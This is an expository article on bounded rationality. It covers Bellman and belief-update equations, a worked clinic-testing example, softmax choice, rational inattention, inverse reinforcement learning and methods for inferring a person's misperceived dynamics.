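# Bounded rationality as biased belief updating and misperceived dynamics

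## Decision problems, beliefs and learning from behaviour

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents, such as people, firms, animals or machines, decide when their information and computing power are limited. It starts from the observation that people often act against their own interests in systematic ways. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists describe this behaviour with mathematical models, which differ in where the error arises. In the usual model, it arises when the agent chooses. The agent knows what it wants and how the world works, but it chooses with random error, picking the better option more often than the worse one. In richer models, the agent may plan well for a world that works differently from the real one, or learn the wrong thing from what it sees. The difference matters for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour, because the same act can look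 like an odd preference under one model and a mistake under another.

The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who set out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace the "global rationality" that economic theory ascribed to people. By his account, the classical theory requires people to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in most versions, know how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity, so he proposed simpler procedures. Someone selling a house may settle on an acceptable price, $15,000 in his example, and take the first offer that reaches it. This aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In two chess positions that Simon tried, a procedure of this sort cut roughly 10^24 legal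 continuations to fewer than 100 lines of play. (Simon used the term "limited" rationality in the paper; "bounded" first appeared in a 1957 book.) He also observed that people simplify their picture of the world to keep a problem manageable, and that the gaps between this picture and reality help explain their behaviour. Models of misperceived dynamics express this idea mathematically.

### Decision problems

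Nobody can measure an error without a standard of correct choice. For decisions that unfold over time the usual standard is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define by a handful of ingredients:

- The state, s, describes the world at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past as well would not improve a prediction of what comes next.
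- The action, a, is what the agent does at that moment.
- The reward, R(s, a), is a number that measures how good it is for the agent to take action a in state s. It stands for the agent's preferences.
- The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards, so that a reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its face value.

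The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, which is sometimes the more natural interpretation. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves exactly like one that does not discount but faces a 5% chance, after every step, that the process ends.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The highest value that any policy can reach, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

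V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum is over all next states s′.

In words, the best value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted best value of wherever that action leads. The bracket is the value of a single action, usually written Q(s, a). V appears on both sides, so we can solve the equation by putting any guess for V on the right, computing the left, and using each result as the next guess. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and the guesses converge to it.

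The optimal policy then takes the action with the highest Q in every state and, ties aside, never randomises. Real behaviour almost always looks random to some degree, so anyone fitting these models to data has to say where the randomness comes from.

### Beliefs

A Markov decision process assumes that the agent fully observes the state, which clinicians, drivers and investors cannot do. A partially observable Markov decision process adds an observation model, O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agent observes o after it takes action a and the world moves to state s′. For example, the accuracy of a medical test can be written as an observation model.

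Such an agent has to act on a belief, b, which is its probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a), with the sum running over all old states s.

The sum carries the old belief forward through the dynamics. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot recognises the third square, the goal, on sight, but the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and goes the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays put. At first the robot gives each ordinary square a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see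 the goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, which raises the probability of the fourth square to 0.74. The robot has largely worked out where it is by twice not seeing the goal, but this required correct dynamics as well as a correct observation model, since both enter the formula.

A belief computed in this way contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent needs no other memory. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which turns observations into beliefs, and a policy, which turns beliefs into actions. Beliefs replace states in the Bellman equation. The equation needs no separate term for the value of information, because the value of an action already includes the benefit of making better decisions later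 with a more precise belief.

### The clinic example

The clinic example adapts a simulation that Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar ran in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021). A patient is ill or healthy with equal probability. At each step the clinician can order a test, declare the patient ill or declare the patient healthy. A test subtracts 1 from the clinician's reward and gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether the patient is ill or healthy. A declaration closes the case, adding 10 if it is correct and subtracting 36 if it is wrong. The discount factor is 0.95. In the original simulation the agent is unsure how accurate the tests are. In this version the clinician knows all of these numbers, so it is possible to find the ideal policy by hand.

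The patient's condition does not change between tests, so the sum in Bayes' rule drops out. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a negative result divides them by the same number. A positive and a negative result cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead, the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones.

Declaring the patient ill at belief b has an expected value of 10b − 36(1 − b) = 46b − 36, which is positive when b is above 0.783. The belief exceeds this threshold after two positive tests but not after one. Whether declaring is then the best action depends on the value of another test.

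A convenient way to find out is to guess a policy, compute its values and check them against the Bellman equation. Suppose that the clinician tests until one kind of result leads by three and then declares accordingly. Write V0, V1 and V2 for the values at leads of 0, 1 and 2. At a lead of 3 the clinician declares, which is worth 6.64. Each of the other values is the cost of a test plus 0.95 times the average value of where the result leads:

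V0 = −1 + 0.95 × V1

V1 = −1 + 0.95 × (0.58 × V2 + 0.42 × V0)

V2 = −1 + 0.95 × (0.638 × 6.64 + 0.362 × V1)

The first line has a single term because either result produces a lead of one, in one direction or the other, and the problem is symmetric. The weights in the other two lines are the probabilities that the next test is positive or negative, given the current belief. The solution is V0 = −0.41, V1 = 0.62 and V2 = 3.24. At a lead of 3, one more test would bring the clinician either to a lead of 4, where a declaration is worth 8.50, or back to a lead of 2. Testing again is therefore worth −1 + 0.95 × (0.671 × 8.50 + 0.329 × 3.24), or 5.43.

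| Lead of positive tests | Belief in illness | Chance that the next test is positive | Declare ill now | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −13.00 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | −3.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 2.86 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.671 | 6.64 | 5.43 |

Testing is better at leads of 0, 1 and 2, and declaring is better at 3. At longer leads no single result could change the diagnosis or make further testing worthwhile, so another test would be wasted. The guess therefore passes the check at every lead. The ideal clinician declares the patient ill once positive tests outnumber negative ones by three, and healthy once negatives outnumber positives by three.

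At a lead of 2, testing again is only slightly better than declaring at once. The test costs 1, and the delay takes another 0.14 off the 2.86 that the clinician could have had immediately. But there is a 36% chance of a negative result, which would save the clinician from a declaration that is no longer worth making. That protection is worth 1.52, compared with a total cost of 1.14. At a lead of 3, the cost rises to 1.33 and the protection is worth only 0.12.

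The ideal clinician orders an average of 6.4 tests per patient and gets 92.7% of the diagnoses right. The value at the start is still slightly negative because the tests and the delay outweigh the gains. Declaring a diagnosis immediately is worse, with a value of −13, and testing forever is worse still, at −20.

This problem derives from the tiger problem, in which an agent listens at two closed doors to find out which one hides a tiger. Listening has a reward of −1 and is right 85% of the time. Opening the correct door has a reward of +10, and opening the wrong one has a reward of −100. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When they lowered the accuracy to 65%, the required difference rose to five. The right amount of evidence thus depends heavily on its reliability, and an agent that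 misjudges the reliability will stop at the wrong time even if the rest of its reasoning is perfect.

### Where an agent can go wrong

A clinician who declares after two positive tests departs from the ideal policy, but the loss is modest. Calculated the same way, the value of the clinician's policy is −0.73 per patient, compared with −0.41 for the ideal one, and the share of correct diagnoses falls to 84.5%. Several faults could produce this behaviour.

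One fault lies in the choice itself. The clinician has the right belief and correctly estimates the value of each action, but sometimes takes a worse action anyway. The standard model of this fault is softmax choice, in which better actions are more probable but not certain.

Another source of error is the clinician's model of the world. She may think the tests are more accurate than they are, or wrongly believe that patients recover on their own during testing. She plans well given her subjective dynamics, which are the dynamics and observation model she believes to be true, but these differ from the actual ones.

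Finally, the clinician may err in how she updates her beliefs. She may know how accurate the tests are and still let a result change her beliefs too much, or hardly at all. A biased belief update is any change of belief that departs from Bayes' rule applied to the true observation model and dynamics. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include a clinician who calculates correctly but is wrong about the tests' accuracy, so the line between a wrong model and wrong learning is not sharp.

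In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) build a longer list by modifying the Bellman equation term by term. They soften the maximum to produce noisy choice, and distort the dynamics to produce optimism or an illusion of control. They also change the reward to produce loss aversion, replace the sum of rewards with their maximum, and alter the discounting to produce short-sightedness. They count an agent as irrational if, for at least one possible reward, its planning yields a policy worth less than the optimal one. This definition is clear but leaves room for dispute over the later items, because an agent that weighs losses heavily or cares little about next year may be making a mistake or may simply have those preferences. A false belief about a test's accuracy does not raise this doubt, because the test's accuracy is a matter of fact.

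Their agents see the state of the world directly, so the catalogue does not cover belief updating. Jarrett and colleagues add it by describing an agent with a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions, and a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs. Both can be imperfect. They point out that in most earlier models the best recognition policy is trivially either perfect Bayesian inference or no inference at all, because the agent sees everything.

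### The reverse problem

So far we have reasoned from reward, dynamics and beliefs to behaviour. An observer usually has the behaviour and wants to infer the rest. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for machine learning as finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They noted that many reward functions fit any one policy.

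Economists had been working on much the same problem for years under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. For example, one group estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to calculate the effect of a lower tax. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward to train a system with. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer what travellers care about in a route.

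Both fields assume that the people they observe are rational, and the inferred reward is only as reliable as that assumption. If a clinician declares a diagnosis after two positive tests, an analyst who assumes she is an ideal decision-maker must conclude that she assigns a loss of less than 36 to a wrong diagnosis; a loss of 30, for example, would make two tests enough. If she stopped at two only because she overestimates the tests' accuracy, the analyst underestimates how much she cares about a wrong diagnosis.

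Jarrett and colleagues state the reverse problem in a form that leaves this choice open. A planner maps parameters (reward, discount factor, beliefs about the dynamics, degrees of bias) to behaviour. The analyst fixes some of the parameters and searches for values of the others that make the planner's behaviour match the observed behaviour as closely as possible. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, only the reward is free. A hospital could instead decide what correct and incorrect diagnoses ought to be worth, hold those values fixed, and estimate how far and in what ways its clinicians depart from the ideal. The analyst has to fix something in either case, because behaviour alone supports no conclusion about an agent without some assumptions about that agent. Jarrett and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021 and found that, with few exceptions, earlier work had fixed the errors at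 zero or close to it.

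## Noisy optimality

Noisy optimality is the assumption that an agent has correct beliefs and chooses actions with a probability that rises with their value. Its standard form is softmax choice, which roboticists call Boltzmann choice and economists call the multinomial logit. The agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ), where the sum is over all available actions a′.

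The temperature, τ, sets how random the choices are. When it is close to zero, the best action gets almost all of the probability. As it rises, the probabilities approach equality. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives

π(a | s) ÷ π(a′ | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) / τ)

so only the difference in value matters. At a temperature of 1, each extra point of value multiplies the odds by about 2.7. It follows that the best action is always the most likely one and that expensive errors are rarer than cheap ones. Errors also have no direction of their own: a softmax agent has no tendency to stop too early or too late, except where one of those errors happens to cost less.

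We can see all of this in the clinic example by applying softmax choice at a temperature of 1 to the ideal values.

| Lead of positive tests | Best action | Likeliest error | Cost of the error | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test | Declare, either way | 12.59 | 7 in a million |
| 1 | Test | Declare ill | 4.42 | 1.2% |
| 2 | Test | Declare ill | 0.38 | 41% |
| 3 | Declare ill | Test | 1.21 | 23% |
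| 4 | Declare ill | Test | 1.43 | 19% |

The clinician often declares too early at a lead of 2, where the loss from the error is small, and almost never declares without any evidence. She also keeps testing needlessly at a lead of 3 about 23% of the time. Oddly, at longer leads, even a clinician who is virtually certain of the diagnosis is predicted to order another test 18% of the time, because the loss from one more test never exceeds 1.5 (1 for the test and at most 0.5 for the delay).

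### Reasons the observer cannot see

People in the same recorded situation often choose differently, which an optimal policy alone cannot explain. Economists explain this by assuming that the agent sees something the observer does not. Daniel McFadden developed this idea for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to decisions over time in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Rust modelled Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who faced a stopping problem like the clinician's because he had to decide when to replace engines.

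In this model each action carries a preference shock, ε(a), in addition to its ordinary reward. The shock is a temporary bonus or penalty that the agent knows about and the observer does not. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). With two actions, it picks a over a′ whenever ε(a′) − ε(a) is smaller than Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′). Suppose that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with scale τ. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so the observer sees the agent choose a with probability

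1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) / τ))

This is the softmax formula for two actions, and the same result holds for any number of them.

An agent that plans ahead also knows that it will face new shocks at every later step and can take advantage of them. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ). This expression replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation:

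V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Machine-learning researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. It approaches the ordinary Bellman equation as τ approaches zero. At higher temperatures it gives more value to states with several good options, since one of them may come with a favourable shock. This favours testing in the clinic, because the clinician can still choose after a test but not after a declaration. With soft values at a temperature of 1, the clinician declares too early at a lead of 2 only 30% of the time, but keeps testing at a lead of 3 about 32% of the time.

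On this interpretation, the clinician makes no mistake. When she declares after two positive tests, she has a reason that isn't in the records, perhaps a backlog at the laboratory or a patient who needs an answer before travelling. The temperature then measures how much of her motivation is missing from the data, and lowering it would not improve her decisions.

The derivation depends on the exact distribution of the shocks. Rawat and Rust concede that assuming independent Gumbel shocks is restrictive, but explain that economists accept this because it leads to simple formulas, whereas normally distributed shocks do not. Matějka and McKay observe in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should have this distribution.

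### Paying for precision

Softmax choice can also describe an agent for whom precise choice is expensive. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that has to flee from a predator. If it compared every possible path, the predator would eat it first. In their model, an agent starts from default probabilities, p0, which it would follow without any thought, and moves to final probabilities, p. The move uses up resources in proportion to the information it requires, so the agent picks p to maximise

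Σ p(a) U(a) − τ Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p0(a))

where U(a) is the gain from action a. The second sum is zero when the agent keeps to its defaults and grows as it moves away from them. To find the maximum, we set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero while keeping the total probability at 1. The solution makes p(a) proportional to p0(a) exp(U(a) / τ), and if the defaults are all equal, this is softmax choice.

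For example, suppose the clinician has a lead of 2 and would by default toss a coin between testing and declaring the patient ill. Always testing would gain her 0.19 on average, but at a temperature of 1 the information penalty for that much precision is log 2, or 0.69. She does better to test 59% of the time, which gains her 0.035 with a penalty of half that. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that when a decision has several steps, the value of the later ones, minus their information penalties, counts towards the earlier ones. This leads to a recursion of the same form as the soft Bellman equation.

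Matějka and McKay put the cost elsewhere, in finding out what the actions are worth. Their agent does not know the payoffs at first but can ask any questions it likes about them. It pays λ for each unit by which the answers reduce its uncertainty, which comes to roughly a fixed price per yes-or-no question. It then takes the action that looks best. If it chooses its questions optimally, it takes action i with a probability proportional to

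P0(i) × exp(v(i) / λ)

where v(i) is the true payoff of the action and P0(i) is how often the agent picks it on average over all the payoffs it considers possible. When the actions look alike in advance, the P0 terms are equal and cancel, leaving softmax choice with the price of information as its temperature. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as cutting the price of information to a tenth, so the agent pays more attention when more is at stake.

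An agent of this kind makes mistakes, in the sense that it would sometimes have chosen differently with full information, but it accepts them because avoiding them would take too much effort. A clearer display of test results might reduce that effort and improve the agent's choices, but it would not help a clinician who has good private reasons for their choices. The two may still choose each option with the same frequency. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one set of prior beliefs, a model with costly information can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model with additive preference shocks, given a suitable measure of information cost.

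The two explanations can make different predictions when the options change. Adding an option never makes an existing one more popular under preference shocks, but it can when information takes effort to acquire. Matějka and McKay describe an agent that always takes a safe option because checking whether a second one is better isn't worth the effort. Adding a third option, which is either excellent or disastrous, makes checking worthwhile. The agent then sometimes learns that the second option is good, and takes it.

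### Inferring rewards from noisy choices

Softmax choice makes inverse reinforcement learning an ordinary statistical problem, because every action has some probability under every candidate reward. Rawat and Rust credit the first such method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, multiplies it by the softmax probability of the observed actions under each reward function, and obtains a posterior.

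Suppose an analyst thinks the clinician is equally likely to assign a loss of 36 or 30 to a wrong diagnosis. At a temperature of 1, a clinician with a loss of 36 declares at a lead of 2 in 41% of cases. Solving the problem again with a loss of 30 raises this to 53%. If the analyst counts only decisions at a lead of 2, a single declaration raises the probability of the smaller loss from 50% to 57%, and ten in a row raise it to 93%.

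Ramachandran and Amir apply the softmax formula to ordinary values, as in the table above. These are the values for an agent that will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Rawat and Rust therefore say that the method treats randomness as optimisation error, meaning that the agent makes mistakes now but plans as if it will never make another.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues generalized in 2010, uses soft values instead. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which in the clinic could be the numbers of tests, correct declarations and wrong declarations. Many policies would match the demonstrator's average total for each feature. The method selects the most random of them, so that the model assumes no more structure than the data require. The resulting policy is softmax choice with values from the soft Bellman equation,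 and the feature weights define the reward.

To find the weights, the analyst starts with a guess, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates the feature totals the resulting policy would produce. If the real clinician orders fewer tests than the simulated one, the analyst raises the penalty on tests and solves again. When all the totals match, the weights are also the ones that make the observed behaviour most probable. Ziebart's group had applied an earlier version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes the researchers had held back to check it.

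Ordinary and soft values lead to different predictions when paths branch. Suppose a driver can go left or right, the road on the right later forks into two routes, and all three routes are equally good. With ordinary values, the driver goes left half of the time and takes each route on the right a quarter of the time. Rawat and Rust consider it a defect that equally good routes get different probabilities, and they call this label bias. With soft values, the road on the right is worth more because it leaves a choice open, and the driver takes each route a third of the time. But if the two routes on the right are practically the same, the prediction from ordinary values is more sensible.

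### Duplicated options

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to the softmax formula that is now known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A traveller likes the bus and the train equally and takes each half of the time. The company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. Softmax now gives each vehicle a probability of one third, so the train loses passengers even though the traveller has no meaningful new option. In the preference-shock derivation, this happens because each bus gets its own independent shock, which gives the buses two chances to rank highest.

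The same thing could happen in the clinic if new software offered two buttons for declaring a patient ill. At a lead of 2, the predicted share of early declarations would rise from 41% to 58%, although the decision itself had not changed. Testing would still be the most likely single action, but the clinician would make the wrong choice more often than the right one.

Robots run into this problem constantly, because any path through a room has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose to divide the weight of each path by the amount of similar company it has:

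P(path) is proportional to exp(R(path)) ÷ Σ similarity(path, other path), where the sum is over all possible paths, including the path itself.

Three identical paths then share the probability that one of them would have had alone. To test this, Bobu and colleagues showed people recruited online a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. A different group saw two extra paths on the right, as short as the original one. Softmax choice predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the new model predicted no change. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the new model's. However, this group had only 37 people, and they slightly preferred one of the paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

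The correction also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. A softmax model learns too much from an unusual path and too little from a path with many near-copies, because the copies lead it to assign that path a low probability whatever the person wants. But to apply the correction, the analyst has to choose which features to use in judging similarity. In one test that combined demonstrations from 12 people, the new model's conclusions were less consistent than the softmax model's.

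Rationally inattentive agents avoid the problem if they know in advance that two options have the same payoff. Matějka and McKay prove that such an agent treats the duplicates as a single option, so the second bus takes passengers only from the first.

### Why researchers keep using it

Softmax choice adds at most one parameter, the temperature, to the model of a perfect agent. Many researchers fix the temperature at 1, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) do in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature. The choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, so analysts can fit the model with standard statistical methods. Some allowance for error is also necessary in practice. A model of a perfect agent gives zero probability to anything but the best action, so one needless test in a thousand records would refute it, whereas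 under softmax choice that test is only somewhat unlikely.

The main alternative is to train a model to imitate people without assuming that they want anything in particular. This requires a lot of data from the setting in question, and the model may fail in other settings. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticise softmax choice but acknowledge that when people are close to optimal, it can predict their behaviour in new situations from very little data, because the reward carries over.

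Noisy optimality also handles small, unmodelled influences well. Fatigue, a full waiting room or a glance at the clock may each tip a close decision, and no analyst could list every such influence. Treating them as random noise is reasonable if they are unrelated to one another and change from one decision to the next, but not if they consistently push decisions in the same direction.

### The same error every time

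The softmax clinician and one who always declares after two positive tests get similar results, −0.79 and −0.73 per patient respectively, but they behave differently. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a softmax clinician declares at a lead of 2 for ten patients in a row is about 1 in 8,000. No temperature raises it above 1 in 1,000, because the softmax formula never gives the worse of two actions more than an even chance. An analyst who assumes softmax choice can therefore explain the consistent clinician only by assuming she has a different reward, which is why ten early declarations shifted the Bayesian analyst so strongly towards a loss of 30.

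When the reward is known, a softmax model's predictions also don't change if someone keeps making the same suboptimal choice. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work who takes a longer one four days in a row. If the analyst knows that the commuter wants a short walk, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first, because each choice is independent of earlier ones given the state and the reward. The preference-shock model has the same property, since the agent draws new shocks at every step.

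Their remedy is to apply the softmax formula to whole policies. A person adopts policy π with probability proportional to exp(J(π) / τ), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, and then keeps to it. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each observed action now provides evidence about which policy the person has. After someone takes the longer route for four days, the model predicts that they will take it again on the fifth. It would also learn to predict the clinician's habit after a few patients, but not whether she trusts the tests too much or reacts too strongly to their results.

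## Misperceived dynamics

Models of misperceived dynamics describe an agent that knows its reward and chooses the best policy for its subjective dynamics, T̃, which may differ from the true dynamics, T. Its value equation is the Bellman equation with the believed transitions in place of the true ones:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value that the agent expects. The world moves according to T, however, so the value that the agent actually gets from its policy is

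W(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) W(s′)

where π(s) is the action it takes in state s. The two values agree if T̃ is correct. If T̃ is wrong, W can never exceed the value of the ideal policy, while V may lie well above it.

An agent that cannot see the state also has a subjective observation model. An error in this model distorts both how the agent interprets what it has seen and what it predicts it will see next. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, describe behaviour based on a mistaken model as rational but not optimal.

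Suppose the clinician believes that her tests are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. A positive result then multiplies her odds of illness by 4 instead of 7/3, and solving her value equation gives these results:

| Lead of positive tests | Correct belief in illness | Her belief | Declare ill now (her estimate) | Test on (her estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −13.00 | 3.55 |
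| 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 7.29 | 6.82 |

She therefore declares at a lead of 2 every time. She expects to get 94% of diagnoses right and gain 3.55 per patient, but with this rule she actually gets 84.5% right and loses 0.73 per patient.

A smaller mistake would have had the same effect, because stopping at a lead of 2 is best for any believed accuracy between about 75% and 96%. An observer who knows her reward and sees only her stopping rule can therefore tell that she overrates the tests, but not by how much.

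### Ignorance, false belief and simplification

An agent can be unsure about the dynamics without misperceiving them. Suppose two makes of test are equally common, one right 60% of the time and the other 80%, and the clinician does not know which make her hospital bought. She can treat the make as one more hidden part of the state, which gives her an enlarged problem with correct dynamics that she can solve like any other. Two positive results bring her belief in illness to 0.833, slightly less than the 0.845 she would reach if she knew the tests were 70% accurate. After a string of conflicting results, she can infer that she probably has the poorer make. She will do worse than a colleague who knows the make, but across many hospitals, the diagnoses to which she gives an 80% chance will be right 80% of the time.

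A false belief gives the truth little or no weight. False beliefs can come from experience of a different environment. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow suggested that an animal may seem irrational in an artificial experiment while doing something that would serve it perfectly well in the wild. False beliefs can also come from intuitive physics. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green found that people's judgments about projectiles are closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

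An agent may also know the true dynamics but plan with simpler ones because the true ones are too complex. Simon had this in mind when he wrote about simplified pictures of the world, and Reddy and colleagues offer it as an alternative reading of their own model. A clinician might know that a test's accuracy varies with the laboratory, the patient's age and the time of day, yet plan with a single average. Planners with limited attention are similar, but they leave some features of a problem out. If the clinician plans the same way as someone who believes the simple model, their actions are identical. We can tell them apart by asking how the tests work, or by trying to help them. Accurate information would correct a false belief but wouldn't help a clinician who already has it, though a computer that did the planning for her might.

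### Working back from actions to beliefs

The inverse problem for control is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems with quadratic costs. Two later papers came close to estimating a person's subjective dynamics. In *Learning an internal dynamics model from control demonstration* (2013), Matthew Golub, Steven Chase and Byron Yu estimated how users of a brain-machine interface expected it to respond. Their method required linear dynamics, quadratic rewards and a delay in sensory feedback. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), by Michael Herman and colleagues, has equations that represent the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics separately from the real dynamics. But Reddy and colleagues point out that Herman's algorithm and experiments set the two equal. Herman's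 aim was to learn rewards from fewer demonstrations.

An analyst cannot directly observe what people expect their actions to do. To learn the real dynamics, an analyst can collect examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, then fit a model to them. But people who are wrong about the world often expect a different next state from the one that occurs. Reddy and colleagues therefore infer a person's expectations from the values that the person must have assigned to each action.

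They first have the person perform several training tasks with known rewards. The tasks differ in their goals, but the person brings the same subjective dynamics to all of them. Each task i has its own reward, R_i, and its own action values, Q_i, which determine the person's choices by the softmax formula with a temperature of 1. For the values to make sense, they must be ones that somebody who believed T̃ would arrive at by planning. The soft Bellman equation expresses this as a constraint. Define the error

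δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) [ R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′) ]

where V_i is the soft value and the reward may depend on the next state. The error has to be zero for every task, state and action.

The ideal solution is the combination of T̃ and Q_i that makes the observed actions most probable while satisfying all of these constraints. Since this is hard to compute exactly, Reddy and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

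− Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ / 2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the observed actions and is small when the values explain what the person did. The second runs over all tasks, states and actions, and is small when T̃ explains the values. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two. The computer adjusts the values and the dynamics together, so it doesn't have to solve the planning problem from scratch for each candidate T̃. If the states are continuous, it cannot check every one, so it checks a sample that a random policy visits. It also assumes that T̃ predicts a single next state instead of a distribution.

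Many subjective dynamics may fit the same actions. Suppose someone crosses a grid to reach a target. We could explain every step by saying that she expected it to take her straight there. One of the two remedies Reddy and colleagues propose is to use more tasks. If she pressed the same button in the same square on her way to several targets, no single belief that the button leads directly to one target can explain all the presses.

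Their other remedy, the action-intent prior, restricts what the person can believe:

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a), where the sum is over all actions a*.

Here f(a* | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s expects the effect that a* really has. On a grid of 49 squares with four moves, a table of f has 784 entries, while a full table of subjective dynamics has 9,604. However, f can represent only beliefs in effects that some action could bring about. For example, it can represent a person's belief that the left button moves her down, but not that it carries her across the grid.

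### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users whose beliefs they knew. On a seven-by-seven grid, one user had the same false beliefs about the buttons' directions on every square, while another user's confusion varied from square to square. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the recovered dynamics became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. They were much easier to recover when the confusion was uniform. The action-intent prior helped in that case, but its effect was mixed when the confusion varied.

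In another simulation, the arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that the keys controlled velocity and that there was no inertia. The user circled the target or flew past it. The method correctly attributed both false beliefs to the user.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether learning a user's subjective dynamics improves inferences about rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations from the user with uniformly scrambled buttons when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics. It recovered accurate rewards when it instead used subjective dynamics learned beforehand from tasks with known rewards. A variant of Herman's method that fitted rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage procedure.

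In a harder test with real people, twelve participants with an average age of 24 played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics, and the researchers represented a player's beliefs as a mixture of 100 random combinations of these settings. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. The players' actions made the most sense for a game slower than the real one, in which the craft would have built up less speed and the forces on it would have been smaller.

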